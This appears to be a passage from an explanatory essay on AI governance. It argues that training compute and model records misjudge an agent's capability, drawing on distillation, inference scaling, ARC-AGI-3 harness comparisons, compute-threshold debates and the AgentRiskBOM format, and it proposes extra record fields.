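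It could be difficult to tell which version of a model an agent uses. To reduce paperwork, the proposal would let developers group models into families and keep full information for only the most capable members, so the smaller model inside an agent might share an entry with a flagship. The registry would cover models, not agents, so a regulator who wanted to find every agent built on a particular model would need a second register or access to the agents' own bills of materials.

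New York's registration requirement is narrower, since it applies to developers. If the state publishes a list of registered developers, an auditor could check whether the developer of an agent's model is on it. The check would be quick, because the developer's name is one of the few facts that almost every record contains.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of any single model. An auditor who adopted the same approach could flag the booking agent and the invoice agent's frontier model without any compute figure. The auditor would also flag every small model from a large company. Alibaba could well exceed the spending limit, in which case the furniture shop's agent would be flagged for using Qwen3-8B, even though it handles routine messages about table legs. The auditor would miss the tutoring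 agent unless they also looked up the developer of its teacher model.

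## When size and compute misjudge an agent

Screening agents by training compute works only if models trained with more compute are usually more capable. This is true within one family of models, where scaling laws show that performance improves predictably with more parameters, data and compute if the training method stays the same. But an auditor compares models from different companies and years, running inside different agents. An agent whose model took less compute to train can then be more capable because of better training methods or data, distillation, extra computation while the agent is running, or its scaffold.

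### Better methods and data

OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by earlier methods.

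OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare while competitors were catching up. The compute figures are uncertain, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

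An auditor who ranked a GPT-4.5 agent and a GPT-5 agent by the compute used in their models' final training runs would put the GPT-4.5 agent higher. A compute threshold is less prone to this error than a ranking, because it flags both models if both exceed it.

Specialised data can have a similar effect. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on RefCOCO, a test in which a model outlines the object that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 for how closely its outlines matched the correct ones, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. UniLSeg specialises in this kind of task and PaliGemma is a generalist, so the result doesn't show that small models are as capable in general. But many agents do only one task, and for them the score on that task is the relevant measure.

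Gupta and colleagues also report that image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while their operations fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those counts are far too small to cover training on more than a million images, so they must be the operations needed to classify one image. The drop is therefore in the compute needed to run the models, not to train them.

A specialised model may also be dangerous below the legal compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, although its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The argument rests partly on the unusual type of data that ESM3 takes in and produces, and a bill of materials would list that data type under architecture.

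### Distillation

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), distillation separates a model's abilities from its original training run, because a small model can inherit the performance of a larger one. DeepSeek measured the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its own much larger reasoning model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%.

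In a bill of materials, the two copies would have the same architecture and parameter count, and similar training compute, since most of it probably went into the pre-training they share. As with the tutoring agent's model, a reader could learn why one copy is so much better only from the lineage field.

Distillation is one way small models gain new abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. A list of dangerous abilities that "only frontier models have" therefore goes out of date quickly, and so does an auditor's decision not to review small models.

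### More computation at the time of use

A model can spend more computation on each request by reasoning at greater length or by making several attempts. At two operations per active parameter for each token written, one request takes roughly:

$$C_{\text{use}} \approx 2 \cdot N \cdot T \cdot k$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in each attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts. Qwen3-8B uses about 8 × 10¹² FLOP to write one 500-token answer. If the shop's scaffold has it write 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, the model uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1,280 times as much. The training compute in the shop's record is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases.

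*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, half the size of the shop's model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Researchers had the Qwen3 model write a set of answers to each problem and then repeatedly combine them into better ones. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

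Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at inference could make a model below a legal threshold as capable as those above it, but notes that many techniques stop improving results however much computation is added. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. This hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured. It would be larger for problems whose answers are easy to check, since the scaffold has to recognise the best attempt.

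### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the scaffold that testers put around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of one model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for both on the same day:

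| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | About $50,000 | About $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | About $38,000 | About $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | About $48,000 | About $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | About $41,000 | About $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | About $37,000 | About $18,000 |
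| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | About $26,000 | About $17,000 |

Astra's best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the other harness. Its parameter count, architecture and training compute were the same in both, so nobody could have predicted the gap from a record of the model. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, across the games and effort levels it solved in both harnesses, so the higher score didn't come from more computation. A likely explanation is that Astra didn't have to keep working out things it had already learned.

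An auditor can't treat effort settings such as "low" and "max" as measures of how much computation an agent uses. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, and its most expensive run scored barely half as much as its cheapest.

ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the gap might be much smaller for an agent that answers furniture complaints. But the effect isn't unique to Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI set it to keep its reasoning and condense conversations.

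A score is easy to misuse when its harness isn't named. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% figure in its opening without naming the harness there. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

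### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans and colleagues call improvements like these "non-model gains", meaning improvements in capability that are independent of advances in the base model. Their June 2026 position paper divides them by source:

| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation at the time of use | The small Qwen3 model that combines its own answers |
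| Systems gain | Tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts or narrow fine-tuning | Big Sleep, Google DeepMind's agent for finding software flaws |
| Asset gain | Access to restricted data, expertise or equipment | A model with classified data on undisclosed software flaws |

The definition of a non-model gain excludes pre-training and standard post-training, so GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 doesn't count as one. Narrow fine-tuning does count, so any gain from the shop's adapter would be a non-model gain even though the shop lists the adapter with the model. An auditor who reads only the entries outside the model row can therefore miss non-model gains.

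The paper is mainly about "model-level governance", in which a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards before release. This works less well if customers later find abilities that the developer didn't. A scaffold costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy one once its design is public. Gains from assets are the hardest to estimate because few people have access to them, but Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

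They propose that developers keep testing after release, watch for new techniques that get more out of their models, and forecast how far those techniques could go. Developers would also judge what an attacker with given resources and time could achieve, since they can't find a model's absolute limit. Beyond the model, the paper considers several other places to intervene:

- **Systems:** Companies whose products greatly extend a model's abilities would evaluate those products themselves.
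- **Organisations:** Companies would need internal review, clear responsibility and perhaps a licence.
- **Agents:** Rules would cover what people delegate to agents and how agents identify themselves and communicate.
- **Cloud services:** Providers would look for signs of dangerous use, such as suspicious content together with a jump in computation.

Society would also prepare for the harm that these measures fail to prevent, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

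The proposal for systems probably wouldn't cover a refund agent. Goemans and colleagues say that most products built on frontier models don't extend what those models can do, and that asking every product's maker to do frontier safety work may be neither feasible nor useful. They acknowledge that monitoring in the cloud faces serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit from sharing responsibility with its customers, though model developers would also keep duties under the proposal.

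The best objection to the paper is that a weak model limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the well-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as cheap models improve, more people can do harm with them, even if the most dangerous abilities remain at the frontier. That reply is reasonable, but it supports checking both the model and the scaffold, as they also recommend. They don't measure how much each source of capability adds in general, and they call for research on this.

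### The argument over compute thresholds

Critics questioned thresholds well before these results. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues called the FLOP limits arbitrary and noted that several of the largest models fell below the American threshold. In February 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators considerably stretched the phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The Commission did read the phrase broadly in its July 2025 guidelines, but they still cover only the making of a model, not its use.

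Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code also don't address how models are used. He cites four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. Counting the compute used to train reused weights could detect some of the first three, but no count of training compute can detect the last.

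A single total for training compute can also mislead, because an operation in reasoning training may add more capability than one in pre-training. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four to five times a year. A future model could therefore stay well below a compute threshold and still outperform the models the threshold was meant to cover.

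*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, is the best recent defence of using compute to decide which models to regulate. It concedes that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but considers compute the best proxy available before deployment. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. The study would use a threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would update it regularly. This approach doesn't assume that a particular number of operations always produces a particular ability.

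*Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper by Heim and Koessler with the same main title, argues that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid the rules will probably cut the model's capabilities and risks too. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. GPT-5 is an exception, but OpenAI needed a new training method for it, and a developer can't count on finding another whenever it nears a threshold.

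Critics of compute thresholds also have to offer a better first step. Without a threshold, regulators might have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says would ruin many start-ups. The article also notes that some alternatives, such as the number of users, are known only after release. It proposes testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that the tests show to be dangerous. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) similarly treats a threshold as a filter for further scrutiny, and accepts that it doesn't track every risk.

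The defence is convincing for a regulator choosing which unreleased models to examine, but weaker for someone auditing a finished agent. The model is usually on sale by then, so test results may be available, and knowing its compute in advance no longer helps. It is also easy to change an agent's scaffold or let it reason for longer. An auditor should therefore look more closely at an agent whose model has high training compute, but shouldn't skip one because its compute is low.

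### What an agent's own record adds

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls training compute one of the most reliable available guides to a model's performance and potential risks, but proposes regulating agents by how independently they operate. That requires fields describing what an agent is allowed to do. If the shop raised its refund cap from 100 to 10,000 euros, a mistake could cost a hundred times as much, but Qwen3-8B's entry would stay the same.

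*AgentRiskBOM*, by Dutta and Moharir, is designed to record such changes. It lists each tool's source, permissions, side effects and risk tier. It also covers what the agent remembers and for how long, which credentials it holds, which actions need a person's approval, and whether someone could reconstruct an incident from the logs. A program uses some of this information to calculate a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, the sensitivity of the data, exposure to outside systems, lasting memory and weak controls.

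Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format. Seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, and AutoGPT had the highest risk score, 71 out of 100. Dutta and Moharir then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching the model's provider, and their program identified every one. The program is useful for checking an update before it goes live, but this test was easy because it involved comparing two structured files. The program can't detect a change that nobody records.

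Dutta and Moharir's comparison of AgentRiskBOM with other formats is less persuasive. They list 16 things a record might cover and give AgentRiskBOM 14 points and each of the others 2 or fewer. But 13 of the 16 are agent features that they designed AgentRiskBOM to include. They also give AI bills of materials no points for autonomy, although SPDX has a basic field for it. In another test, AgentRiskBOM had the fields needed to identify every type of risk that applied to the 13 agents, but Dutta and Moharir had defined both the risks and the fields.

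The study did not attack any of the agents or check the scores against real incidents. A second scoring formula ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. The scores may help an auditor decide which agent to examine first, but the labels aren't ready to be used as pass marks.

None of the six inputs measures the model's ability. If the shop replaced Qwen3-8B with a much stronger model and kept the same permissions, the risk score could stay the same, even though the new model might find uses for its tools that the old one couldn't. An auditor needs both the model's record and the agent's record, because each can show changes that the other doesn't.

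### Extra fields for the model

A few more fields would make the model's record less misleading:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Evaluation result | Test and version, score, exact model version, tester and date |
| Test harness | Name, version, tools and any provider features in use |
| Reasoning budget | Effort setting, token limit and number of attempts per request |
| Tokens used | Average and highest number per task, from the agent's logs |

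CycloneDX's model card already has a section for quantitative results, and custom properties can hold the rest. For Astra, the shop would enter 62.7% and 99.9% as separate results, each with its harness and effort setting. A single entry of "ARC-AGI-3: 99.9%" would repeat TNW's mistake.

The reasoning budget is a setting of the scaffold, so the shop should record it in the scaffold's entry and link it to the model it applies to. It should also record the tokens used, because ARC Prize's results show that a setting's name can be a poor guide to token use. A rise from 2,000 tokens per complaint to 200,000 would be a good reason to test the agent again, even if the model's version and the scaffold's code had not changed.

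Public benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but the shop should also test the whole agent on its own past complaints, with the same tools and reasoning budget that customers get. If the agent handles 180 of 200 complaints correctly, it scores 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a new model that scores 92% may be no better. The shop should keep these complaints out of the adapter's training data, because a model that has seen the answers could score well and still handle new complaints badly.
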